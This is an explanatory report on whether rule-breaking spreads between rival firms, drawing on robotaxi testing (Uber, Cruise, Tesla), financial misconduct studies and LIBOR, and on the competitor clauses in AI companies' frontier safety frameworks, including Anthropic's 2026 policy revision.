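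The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) refused, saying that developers hadn't agreed on how to judge such information and that a voluntary approach was the quickest way to make progress. NHTSA's list of unfinished recommendations, compiled in January 2024 or later, still includes both requests.

Arizona changed even less. More than a year and a half after the crash, the NTSB found that other developers could still test there exactly as Uber had. Ducey had set up a research institute for automated vehicles in October 2018, but the state hadn't added any requirements for tests with an operator in the car.

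The California DMV formally proposed its rules for cars without drivers in March 2017, a year before Herzberg's death, so the crash can't have been the reason for them. But people could easily credit the crash, because the DMV could approve applications under the rules from April 2, 2018, 15 days after she died.

Industry standards are harder to interpret as a response to the crash in Tempe. In 2019 Ford, General Motors, Toyota and SAE founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Its first guidance covered how to select, train and supervise test drivers, the part of testing that had failed most visibly in Tempe. But SAE had issued guidelines on the same subject in 2015, so the crash may have added urgency to work the industry would have done anyway.

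One death therefore led to new safeguards in Pennsylvania, where officials were already preparing rules, and to almost none in Arizona, which had attracted companies by not having them. Backlash against a company that breaks safety rules may strengthen the rules mostly in places that were already willing to have them.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the required permits but didn't tell California's regulator everything about a crash in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

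Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the DMV, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and the agency learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show what had happened and hadn't mentioned the dragging, even though a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it.

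The DMV received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without drivers. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

Moving to another state didn't help Cruise the way it had helped Uber. Uber had disagreed with one agency about a definition, which Arizona's governor could treat as red tape. Cruise had hidden the worst part of an injury, which would worry officials and passengers anywhere. It also faced federal regulators, who had required companies to report such crashes since 2021. Cruise resumed some tests with human drivers in Arizona and Texas in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

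Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. That was far less than the $1 billion-plus a year General Motors expected to save by leaving the robotaxi business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the scandal wasn't the only reason it left, but Cruise's year without California permits had helped Waymo pull ahead.

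Outsiders cannot tell whether other companies became more or less honest, because they cannot measure what those companies withhold. The absence of a second scandal is therefore only mildly reassuring. Waymo had little reason to imitate Cruise. It kept its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid driverless service to Los Angeles and more of the Bay Area.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2023 but only about 4.5 million the following year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the whole industry retreated. Cruise had been one of the biggest testers, so part of the drop was its own. The totals also exclude miles driven under permits for public service, and Waymo was moving from testing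 to public service at the time, so a company's success could also reduce the test mileage.

California has since tightened its rules. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. In April 2025, the DMV proposed broader reporting duties and adding penalties milder than suspending a permit, such as limiting the size of a company's fleet. Cruise probably added to the pressure for these changes, but San Francisco's fire department had been complaining about Cruise's and Waymo's cars before the crash.

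Milder penalties could make the DMV more credible. If it can only do nothing or impose a suspension that may ruin a company, it may leave smaller breaches unpunished, and other companies will notice.

### Tesla's place outside the testing rules

Tesla has long relied on the exemption that Levandowski tried to use. It classifies both Autopilot and its more ambitious system, which it has sold as "Full Self-Driving", as Level 2 driver assistance. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat must keep watching the road and is responsible for the car.

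Tesla is a borderline case. It has held a California testing permit for years, and it was still on the DMV's list in March 2025, when Cruise was not. But the California DMV has explained that companies don't have to report tests below Level 3. This meant Tesla could put its software in customers' cars without publishing the crash and takeover reports that Waymo had to publish for its test cars. As long as the DMV accepts that Tesla's software is below Level 3, Tesla isn't breaking the testing rules, so it isn't a defector in the sense used here.

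Tesla gains far more from the classification than Uber did from its week of defiance. Uber put 16 cars on the road. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving after NHTSA found that the software could break traffic laws at intersections. Each of those cars could give Tesla experience on real streets, with a paying customer acting as the test driver.

Regulators have moved slowly. In January 2022, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the testing rules should apply to Full Self-Driving, but it didn't go on to treat customers' cars as test vehicles. In July 2022, it accused Tesla of misleading buyers through its advertising, but it didn't rule against the company until December 2025. Tesla changed its marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's licenses. The case was about what Tesla called its system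 and didn't change whether the testing rules applied to it.

Federal regulators required Tesla to recall about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. But NHTSA has not finished acting on a 2020 recommendation to require driver monitoring in all new vehicles with Level 2 systems.

Other carmakers have used the same category. General Motors has sold a Level 2 system for highways since 2017, and Ford since 2021. They may have felt pressure to keep up with Tesla, but it is hard to call this erosion, because driver assistance was legal and popular before Autopilot and both systems use cameras to check that the driver is watching the road.

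Some rivals didn't copy Tesla. Mercedes-Benz got California's approval for a Level 3 system in 2023, which meant accepting the rules that Tesla avoided. In 2021 Waymo stopped calling its technology "self-driving" because, it said, some carmakers were using the term inaccurately. Waymo couldn't easily have copied Tesla anyway, because it wanted to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and so couldn't tell the regulator that a human was always in charge.

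Tesla faced the same problem when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Texas required no special permit at the time, but a law passed that year requires companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless services from 2026. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026.

In the Bay Area, by contrast, Tesla started a ride service in July 2025 with a human driver using its driver assistance system. At the start of 2026, it still hadn't applied for California's permits to test or carry passengers without a driver. The DMV's proposed rules would require a company to record a minimum number of test miles before each step toward driverless service. Tesla's customers have driven many miles with Full Self-Driving, but because the system is classified as driver assistance, Tesla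 hasn't had to report those miles as autonomous testing and has almost no official test record in California.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Uber, 2016 | Cruise, 2023 | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Tested without a permit | Withheld part of a crash | Classed its system as driver assistance |
| Speed of sanction | 7 days | 22 days after the crash, 11 after the DMV got the full video | Over three years, for advertising only |
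| Gain | A week of tests without public reports | Three weeks before the DMV acted | Years of use on customers' cars without test reports |
| Moving to another state | Easy, and Uber did so at once | Possible, but the scandal followed it | Unnecessary for its customers' cars, useful for robotaxis |
| Rivals' response | No known permit holder copied it | No known copying, though it would be hard to see | Some used the same category, others set themselves apart |

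These cases fit the theory that firms copy a breach when the firm that committed it benefits and goes unpunished. Uber and Cruise gained little and lost their permission to operate within weeks, and no other company is known to have copied them. Tesla gained a great deal and lost little, and its category is the only one of the three that other companies have openly used.

However, three cases are too few to show which difference mattered. The quickly punished companies also gained the least, so rivals might have ignored Uber's example even if the DMV had taken a year to respond. The speed of a sanction also depended on the type of conduct. The DMV could revoke a registration or suspend a permit in a day, but it had no such tool against a company that had persuaded it the rule didn't apply.

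Whether a rival copied Tesla also depended on its business. Tesla's approach suited companies that sold cars to drivers but was of little use to those trying to build driverless cars. A regulator trying to predict who will copy a rule-breaker could start with rivals in the same business.

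## Does rule-breaking spread between financial firms?

Misconduct spreads between colleagues at financial firms, but there is much less evidence that it spreads from one firm to its rivals. The main statistical evidence that companies copy each other's false accounts now looks mistaken. In two banking cases, many firms broke or ignored a rule at about the same time, so it is hard to tell who was following whom.

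Finance has much better records than self-driving car testing, because thousands of companies publish accounts every year and regulators describe in detail the misconduct they punish. But financial rules mainly protect investors from false information and banks from failure. A court can order a company to repay investors' losses, but it can't undo a fatal crash. Managers who would follow a rival in exaggerating profits might still refuse to risk someone's life.

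### Using corrected accounts to look for copying

Companies sometimes make their profits look better than they are, for instance by recording next year's sales early. Accountants call this *earnings management*. A company that later admits its accounts were wrong publishes a correction called a restatement, which shows researchers when the errors began and when the company announced them. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) tested whether companies copy each other, using a sample in which those two dates were an average of 2.6 years apart.

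The gap between when a firm starts misreporting and when it announces a restatement helps separate copying from coincidence. Suppose firm X starts inflating its profits in January 1998 and announces a restatement in August 2000. If firm Y starts inflating its profits in 1999, it can't be reacting to the announcement. It may be under the same pressure from investors, or it may have heard about the method from an auditor or director the two firms share. If Y starts in 2001, it could have known both what X did and what happened to X afterward.

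Kedia and colleagues collected 2,376 restatements announced between 1997 and 2008, excluding those that raised reported income. For each company in each year, they calculated what share of its industry had announced a restatement in the previous 12 months. They tested whether a higher share made the company more likely to start manipulating its earnings. The comparison group was companies that never restated. They controlled for each company's size, debts and share price performance, and for the share of its industry that had recently started manipulating earnings but hadn't yet admitted it.

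More than half of the companies that started manipulating their earnings did so within a year of a restatement in their industry, but that figure is misleading on its own. About 1.7% of the companies in an average industry restated each year, so an industry of 200 companies would have three or four restatements a year. Almost any company that started manipulating its earnings there would do so soon after a restatement, even if it had never heard about it.

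The American Accounting Association's press release *Painful though they are, company restatements spur similar misreporting by others* describes how America Service Group, a healthcare company, restated its accounts after manipulating almost $2.5 million over five years. Within two and a half months, three other companies in its industry had started managing their earnings. Koh conceded that a link between so few firms might be a coincidence.

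### How large the effect was

In the years before 2003, a company was more likely to start manipulating earnings when more companies in its industry had recently restated their earnings. Kedia and colleagues compared an industry in which no companies had restated with one in which 2.7% had. Companies in the second industry were 15% more likely to start manipulating earnings in 1997–99 and 11% more likely in 2000–02, relative to an average chance of 2.4% a year.

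These effects are small in absolute terms. In an industry of 100 companies, a 15% increase means about 2.8 new manipulators a year instead of 2.4. The estimates imply roughly one additional manipulator for every eight restatements in the first period and one for every ten in the second. At those rates, imitation would die out quickly if each imitator had no more influence than the company it copied.

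Companies also tended to manipulate the same part of their accounts, such as revenue, that another company had restated. Rajgopal, one of the researchers, called restatements "handbooks of trickery". A restatement can therefore spread a technique even if rivals learn nothing new from it about the chance of punishment. Similarly, Uber's argument about the word "autonomous" could have been useful to other companies whatever happened to Uber.

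The researchers found the same pattern, but weaker, among companies in the same metropolitan area. These companies are often in different industries, so a slump in one market is less likely to explain why they all started manipulating their earnings. But they may still share auditors, banks and a local business culture.

The link weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required top executives to certify their companies' accounts and tightened internal controls. Kedia and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, and suggest that it wore off when contagion returned in 2006–08. But the estimated effect of other companies' restatements rose only from 2.7 in 2003–05 to 3.1 in 2006–08, compared with 13.3 in 1997–99. Although the later estimate was statistically significant and the earlier one wasn't, such a small difference is little evidence that deterrence wore off.

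### Whether punishment stopped the copying

Kedia and colleagues reported that companies didn't copy a firm that regulators or investors had punished. They separated restatements that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from those that didn't, and did the same for class actions, in which investors sue together. They argued that punishing one firm raises the penalty other companies expect.

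The table gives their estimates for the two periods in which they found clear contagion within industries. A higher number means a stronger link between restatements and later manipulation by other companies. The *p*-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no link.

| Type of restatement | 1997–99 | 2000–02 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC action | 29.5 (*p* = 0.33) | 4.3 (*p* = 0.20) |
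| No SEC action | 12.7 (*p* = 0.01) | 5.4 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Class action | 29.5 (*p* = 0.20) | 4.3 (*p* = 0.19) |
| No class action | 12.4 (*p* = 0.02) | 5.4 (*p* < 0.01) |

The estimates for punished companies aren't statistically significant, but they are more than twice as large as the estimates for unpunished companies in 1997–99 and only slightly smaller in 2000–02. They are imprecise because the SEC acted against few of the restating companies, 40 of 179 in the first period and 67 of 399 in the second.

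The estimates are not clearly lower for punished companies than for unpunished ones, so they don't show that punishment stopped the copying. The results are compatible with either strong deterrence or none. The study of fines at American paper mills is much better evidence that punishing one firm makes others more careful.

The contrast between large and small companies is more convincing. In 2003–08, the estimate was 12.3 after restatements by companies that were large for their industry and 0.5 after restatements by small ones. Restatements announced in a press release were also more strongly linked to later manipulation than those disclosed less prominently. Both results make sense if managers imitate companies they notice.

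Kedia and colleagues found no significant link between the most severe 25% of restatements and later manipulation by other firms. They suggest that managers see extreme manipulation as something they would never do, just as people might copy speeding but not murder. This could plausibly apply to safety rules too, since a firm might copy a rival that skips some paperwork but not one that disables its brakes. But the estimates for severe cases were too imprecise to confirm this explanation.

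### The 2026 re-examination

All these results depend on Kedia and colleagues having measured the timing correctly. Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026), in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, reproduced the original finding but showed that it was sensitive to how they measured the key variables. When they reduced the measurement error, the result reversed. Companies in the same industry or area tended to manipulate their earnings at the same time as the restating company and reported less aggressively after its restatement.

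An error in a date can make it look as if one company copied another when both started breaking the rules at the same time. Suppose X and Y both start inflating their profits in March 2000. X announces a restatement in November 2001. Y later admits to false accounts, but only from January 2002 onward. Y then appears to have started two months after X's announcement, although it had already been inflating its profits for almost two years.

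Kedia and colleagues had considered that companies might date the start of their earnings manipulation too late. They argued that a company had little reason to admit only part of the problem and risk a worse scandal later. They also accepted that if the dates were too late, the study would be about why companies continue manipulating their earnings rather than why they begin.

The re-examination is more convincing, partly because Lewis-Western and colleagues reproduced the earlier result before changing anything, so the disagreement doesn't come only from studying different companies or years. They also traced the result to particular choices, and they found either no contagion or less aggressive reporting when they used several other measures of earnings management.

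The other measures matter because a study of restatements can only count companies that eventually admitted a problem. Suppose 5% of companies in each of two industries start manipulating their earnings. The first industry has just had a scandal, so auditors look harder there and catch 60% of the manipulators, compared with 40% in the second. Researchers would count 3% of companies in the first industry as new manipulators and 2% in the second, and might conclude that the scandal had encouraged manipulation. Researchers can usually estimate how aggressive a company's accounting is from its published accounts, whether or not the company is caught.

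Such estimates have their own problems. Many rely on *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Accruals involve judgment, which makes them easy to manipulate, but they can also be high because a business is growing quickly. A nervous company might also switch to manipulation that doesn't show up in accruals. The re-examination is therefore stronger evidence that copying wasn't widespread than that companies became more honest.

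Investors' reactions may explain why companies became more cautious. Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that when a restatement hurt one company's share price, the prices of other companies in its industry fell too. The drop was larger for companies with unusually high accruals. Lewis-Western and colleagues reproduced this result as well, and found that the shift toward less aggressive reporting was most noticeable among companies that had previously used accruals more liberally. So the companies that investors seem to have trusted least after a scandal were also the most likely to change their reporting.

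Companies can also try to show investors that they are different from the one that restated its accounts. *The Spillover Effect of Financial Restatements on Peer Firms' Stock Repurchases* (Wu, 2021) estimates that one company's restatement makes its competitors 12.9% more likely to buy back their own shares. Wu's explanation is that companies with better accounting use buybacks to set themselves apart from those with worse accounting. Buying back shares takes cash, which a company with overstated profits might not have. But a buyback doesn't make anyone's accounts more accurate, so a company can spend heavily in response to a rival's restatement without improving its own compliance.

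### What happens when honest advisers get dishonest colleagues

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) has much better evidence of influence, from American financial advisers. Finding several dishonest advisers in the same office is weak evidence that they influenced each other, because dishonest people may choose to work together. The researchers solved this problem by studying mergers, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen.

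Suppose two advisory firms merge, each with an office in Atlanta and one in Boston. Only the first firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. After the merger, the second firm's Atlanta advisers share an office with the offenders, but its Boston advisers don't. If the second firm's Atlanta advisers then commit more misconduct than its Boston advisers, firm-wide policies can't explain the difference, because both groups worked for the same firm.

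Dimmock and colleagues found that after a merger between financial advisory firms, an adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. They counted only the colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the adviser's misconduct after it, so the adviser couldn't have caused the colleagues' offenses. This avoids Manski's reflection problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether a group influenced one of its members or the member influenced the group.

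In a 2015 working-paper version, Dimmock and colleagues reported that across 483 mergers, 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase in that rate would mean about 25 offenders per 1,000 advisers instead of 18. An adviser's own past was a much stronger predictor. About 15% of advisers with a recent offense committed another after the merger, compared with 1.65% of other advisers.

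To test whether the result could have arisen by chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the advisers to other offices within their merged firms 5,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The largest effect from these random reassignments was less than half the real one. The result also held when they compared offices of the same firm in the same county, and when they accounted for supervisors who had committed misconduct themselves.

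The influence seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when the new colleagues came from the larger of the two offices. These differences were only marginally significant in the working paper, but they fit the bad-apple experiments, in which cooperative people gave less when their group contained more selfish members.

Research Live's *Viral actions*, a description of the research for a general audience, reports that the study's "social multiplier" was 1.59, meaning that each act of misconduct leads to about 0.59 more through its influence on colleagues. If so, preventing 100 offenses directly would also prevent about 59 others. The optimal punishment for an offense should therefore reflect the harm to clients of other advisers it influences, as well as to the offender's own clients.

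But advisers in the same office can watch each other work, explain their methods and reassure each other that nobody checks. The managers of a rival company usually know only what they read in the news. The merger study shows that misconduct can spread through personal contact, but we can't tell from it whether a public announcement is enough to spread it.

People can carry misconduct between firms when they change jobs, so closing down a firm that breaks the rules can spread misconduct to its rivals as well as warn them. Dimmock and colleagues report that after regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage notorious for fraud, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, now has additional requirements for firms that hire many people from disciplined firms.

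Personal contact may also explain why misconduct clusters in particular places. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2018) found that a company was more likely to commit financial misconduct when more of its neighbors did, especially if they were of similar size or had chief executives of similar age. The paper attributes this to companies influencing each other rather than to regional differences in enforcement. But waves of company misconduct also coincided with local political corruption, which could mean that dishonesty spreads between businesses and politicians, or that something about the place makes both less honest.

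### Barclays and the LIBOR rate

Barclays changed a false figure to match its rivals' figures more closely, and regulators found evidence of instructions to do so. The figure contributed to LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was meant to show the interest rate at which large banks borrowed from each other. Trillions of dollars in loans and other contracts depended on LIBOR.

Each day, a panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. Individual submissions were public, so a bank that submitted an unusually high rate risked signaling that other banks considered it unsafe.

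In late 2007, at the start of the financial crisis, journalists were asking why other banks were charging Barclays so much. Senior managers responded by telling the staff who submitted the bank's dollar rate to bring it closer to other banks' rates. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, managers said that submitting a high rate compared with other banks put Barclays's "head above the parapet".

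Barclays thought other banks were submitting rates that were too low for market conditions. In its order against the bank, the CFTC (2012) found that Barclays then submitted lower rates than it considered appropriate at times between August 2007 and early 2009, mostly for dollars but sometimes for yen and sterling.

The way LIBOR was calculated made it pointless for one bank to be honest alone. Suppose 16 banks each really pay 3.0% to borrow, but 15 of them submit 2.8%. If the last bank honestly submits 3.0%, the administrator discards its figure as one of the four highest, and LIBOR is still 2.8%. The honest bank gets bad publicity without making the rate any more accurate. At least five banks would have to submit 3.0% to change LIBOR, and five would raise it only to 2.825%.

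At times in late 2007 and 2008, Barclays employees also told British and American officials that banks' dollar LIBOR submissions, including Barclays' own, were too low. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, later reviewed what it had known and said that two of the clearest warnings about a specific firm were phone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. The FSA concluded that it should have considered the likelihood that banks were submitting artificially low rates. It had been preoccupied with keeping banks solvent, and submitting LIBOR rates wasn't a regulated activity.

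Enforcement came more than four years after those calls. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) fined Barclays £59.5 million on June 27, 2012, after a discount for settling early. Barclays (2012) put the total at £290 million, including the American penalties announced the same day. A bank watching Barclays from 2008 would have seen it submit lower rates and go unpenalized for years.

But it isn't clear that Barclays was copying a breach. Its rivals hadn't openly broken a rule, and Barclays could only infer from market conditions that their figures were false. Its managers also wanted to avoid standing out, so they would have had much the same reason to lower the bank's rate if the other banks' low figures had been honest. Either way, those figures influenced how far Barclays lowered its own.

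Other banks were breaking the rules during the same years as Barclays. In a separate order, the CFTC found that Lloyds TSB and HBOS had attempted to manipulate LIBOR or made false reports at various times between mid-2006 and 2009. Every bank wanted to look safe in the crisis, so several could have submitted low rates without imitating anyone. Barclays stopped making low submissions to avoid bad publicity in early 2009, after the worst of the crisis and more than three years before it was fined. Punishment therefore can't explain why the practice stopped, which suggests that the shared pressure mattered a great deal.

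Barclays also changed submissions to make money for its traders, and its rivals' low rates don't excuse that. A firm can have good evidence that others are cheating and still exaggerate how much they influenced its own cheating. The instructions Barclays managers gave staff are more persuasive evidence than a later excuse would be, because they came before regulators had accused the bank of anything.

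Punishing one bank would have done little to remove the pressure on the other banks on the LIBOR panel. Regulators needed either to make the whole panel more honest at once or to base LIBOR on actual loans, so that a bank couldn't improve its image just by changing an estimate. Britain made submitting LIBOR rates a regulated activity in 2013.

### American banks and risky company loans

In March 2013, three American bank regulators issued joint guidance meant to limit risky lending to companies that already had a lot of debt. These leveraged loans often help investors buy a company using mostly borrowed money. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) warned that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings, before interest, taxes and certain accounting charges, "raises concerns for most industries".

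The guidance wasn't a law and set no fine for exceeding that level. A bank that followed it could lose business immediately. Suppose a bank would earn a 2% fee for arranging a $500 million loan, but the loan would leave the borrower with debt of seven times its earnings. If the bank refuses and a rival accepts, the bank loses the $10 million fee and the risky loan still goes ahead. The bank would be more willing to refuse if it expected every other lender to refuse too.

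Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the guidance reduced leveraged lending mainly at large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators had clarified it. Before then, banks may have doubted that regulators would enforce the guidance, or been unsure what it allowed. The clarification would have helped with both problems, so its effect doesn't show which mattered more.

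Credit Suisse became the most prominent target. In September 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had sent the bank a letter demanding that it immediately address problems with its leveraged lending. In November, the regulators published answers to common questions about the guidance and reported serious weaknesses in how banks made these loans. Leveraged lending by the largest banks then fell.

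It is hard to tell whether singling out one bank brought the others into line, because the report about Credit Suisse and the clarification came less than two months apart, and regulators were also putting pressure on other banks.

Many banks were still arranging loans above the level in the guidance, so Credit Suisse had no clear compliant majority to break away from. Its case is closer to Kleiman's strategy, in which the regulator announces whom it will punish first. The regulator needs to pick a target whose punishment the other firms will notice, and Credit Suisse was one of the largest arrangers of these loans.

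### When the lending moved elsewhere

Borrowers who couldn't get the loans they wanted from the largest banks could go to *nonbanks*, which include investment firms that don't take deposits. Kim, Plosser and Santos found that leveraged lending moved to these lenders. The nonbanks weren't breaking a rule, because the guidance had never applied to them. Unlike Uber, which moved to Arizona, the regulated banks stayed where they were and their customers went elsewhere.

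The nonbanks didn't appear to have laxer lending policies than the banks. But they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their additional leveraged lending. Kim, Plosser and Santos therefore concluded that the guidance had reduced the banks' own leveraged lending, but were less sure that it had made the financial system safer.

Suppose a bank stops making $100 million of risky loans to companies. A nonbank makes them instead, using $30 million from its investors and $70 million borrowed from the same bank. If $20 million of the loans go bad, the nonbank's investors take the whole loss and the bank loses nothing. If $50 million go bad, the investors lose their $30 million and the bank loses the other $20 million. The bank has less to lose than if it had made the loans itself, but it is still exposed to them, and the regulator may find that exposure harder to see.

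A regulator that counted only the banks' own loans would see compliance improve. To learn how much of the risk had disappeared, it would also need to track the borrowers and the new lenders' sources of funding. The same applies to physical safety if a dangerous activity moves from inspected firms to uninspected ones. But while a nonbank's investors can absorb some of the losses a bank would have taken, people near a dangerous activity may face the full danger whichever firm carries it out.

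The guidance gradually lost its authority. In October 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule and that the agencies should have submitted it to Congress. In February 2018, Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said that banks could make loans outside the guidance if they did so safely. By then, banks had much less reason to fear getting into trouble for exceeding six times earnings.

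The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the leveraged lending guidance on December 5, 2025, and the Federal Reserve didn't join their announcement. The two agencies gave two reasons for withdrawing, that the guidance was too restrictive and that it had pushed leveraged lending to nonbanks, which bank regulators don't oversee.

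## What do AI companies' safety policies say they will do if a rival has weaker safeguards?

Several leading AI companies have reserved the right to use weaker safeguards if a rival does, though none has promised to. They reason that if the danger will exist whatever a company does, the company may sacrifice a lot by holding back and achieve little.

An AI company usually describes its safeguards in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and guarding against them. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and security to stop thieves from copying a model. A *competitor clause* makes the company's safeguards depend on what rivals do.

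Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organizations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them seemed to take rivals' models into account when judging the risk from their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The analysis comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

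### OpenAI's conditions and Google DeepMind's changing wording

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The version it published in April 2025 covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a model with "high" or "critical" ability in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if it:

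- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's clause sets a floor by requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and two careful companies are both at 80 when a third releases an equally capable model at 30. If both careful companies had this clause, each could drop to 31, but neither could use the third company as a reason to go lower. The clause prevents an endless downward spiral, but it could still let companies remove most of their protection.

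The clause may change soon, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention rivals' safeguards. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in the September 2025 version, which was still current when GovAI published its analysis, but kept the argument that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It also wrote that it might reduce security for a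 model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define a model's danger partly by comparison with what is already available. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither reaches the critical level, because attackers could use the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon similarly compares a model with public research and tools, which might include rivals' models.

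A company that measures danger against what is already available, as Meta does, could weaken safety less visibly than OpenAI could under its clause. After a rival's release, such a company may conclude that its next model never needed a safeguard, whereas OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering one.

### How Anthropic's emergency exception grew

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

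Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to ordinary competitors. It said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI's later clause, the passage didn't require Anthropic to stay more careful than the rival.

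Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression. They also point out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, so the promise was weaker than it looked even before the company dropped it.

### How the 2026 policy reversed the default

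On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that had implied a pause. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on its rivals, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but it lists strong security against theft by government hackers only as a recommendation for the industry.

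Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of required safeguards and could lower it if rivals did less. Under the new one, it starts lower and does more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't remove any safeguard it was already using. The change affects how well it will protect more dangerous models in the future.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

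If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

**If competitors have strong safety measures**, Anthropic says it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay its own highly capable models until it can. This applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind.

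If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it says it will make a significant effort to match the rival's performance, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these scenarios covers a close rival with weak safeguards. The table compares what the two policies require for a highly capable model.

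| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | All required safeguards, or a pause | A strong safety argument, or a delay |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | All required safeguards, or a pause | Match or exceed the rivals, or delay |
| One close rival has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic's own plans, with no required delay |
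| Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing | All required safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic's own plans, with no required delay |

Anthropic's own plans include keeping records of all its important AI development work, using AI to search those records for security threats, and testing its models for signs of dangerous goals. But the company can continue developing AI even if these measures fall short of what it thinks the industry needs.

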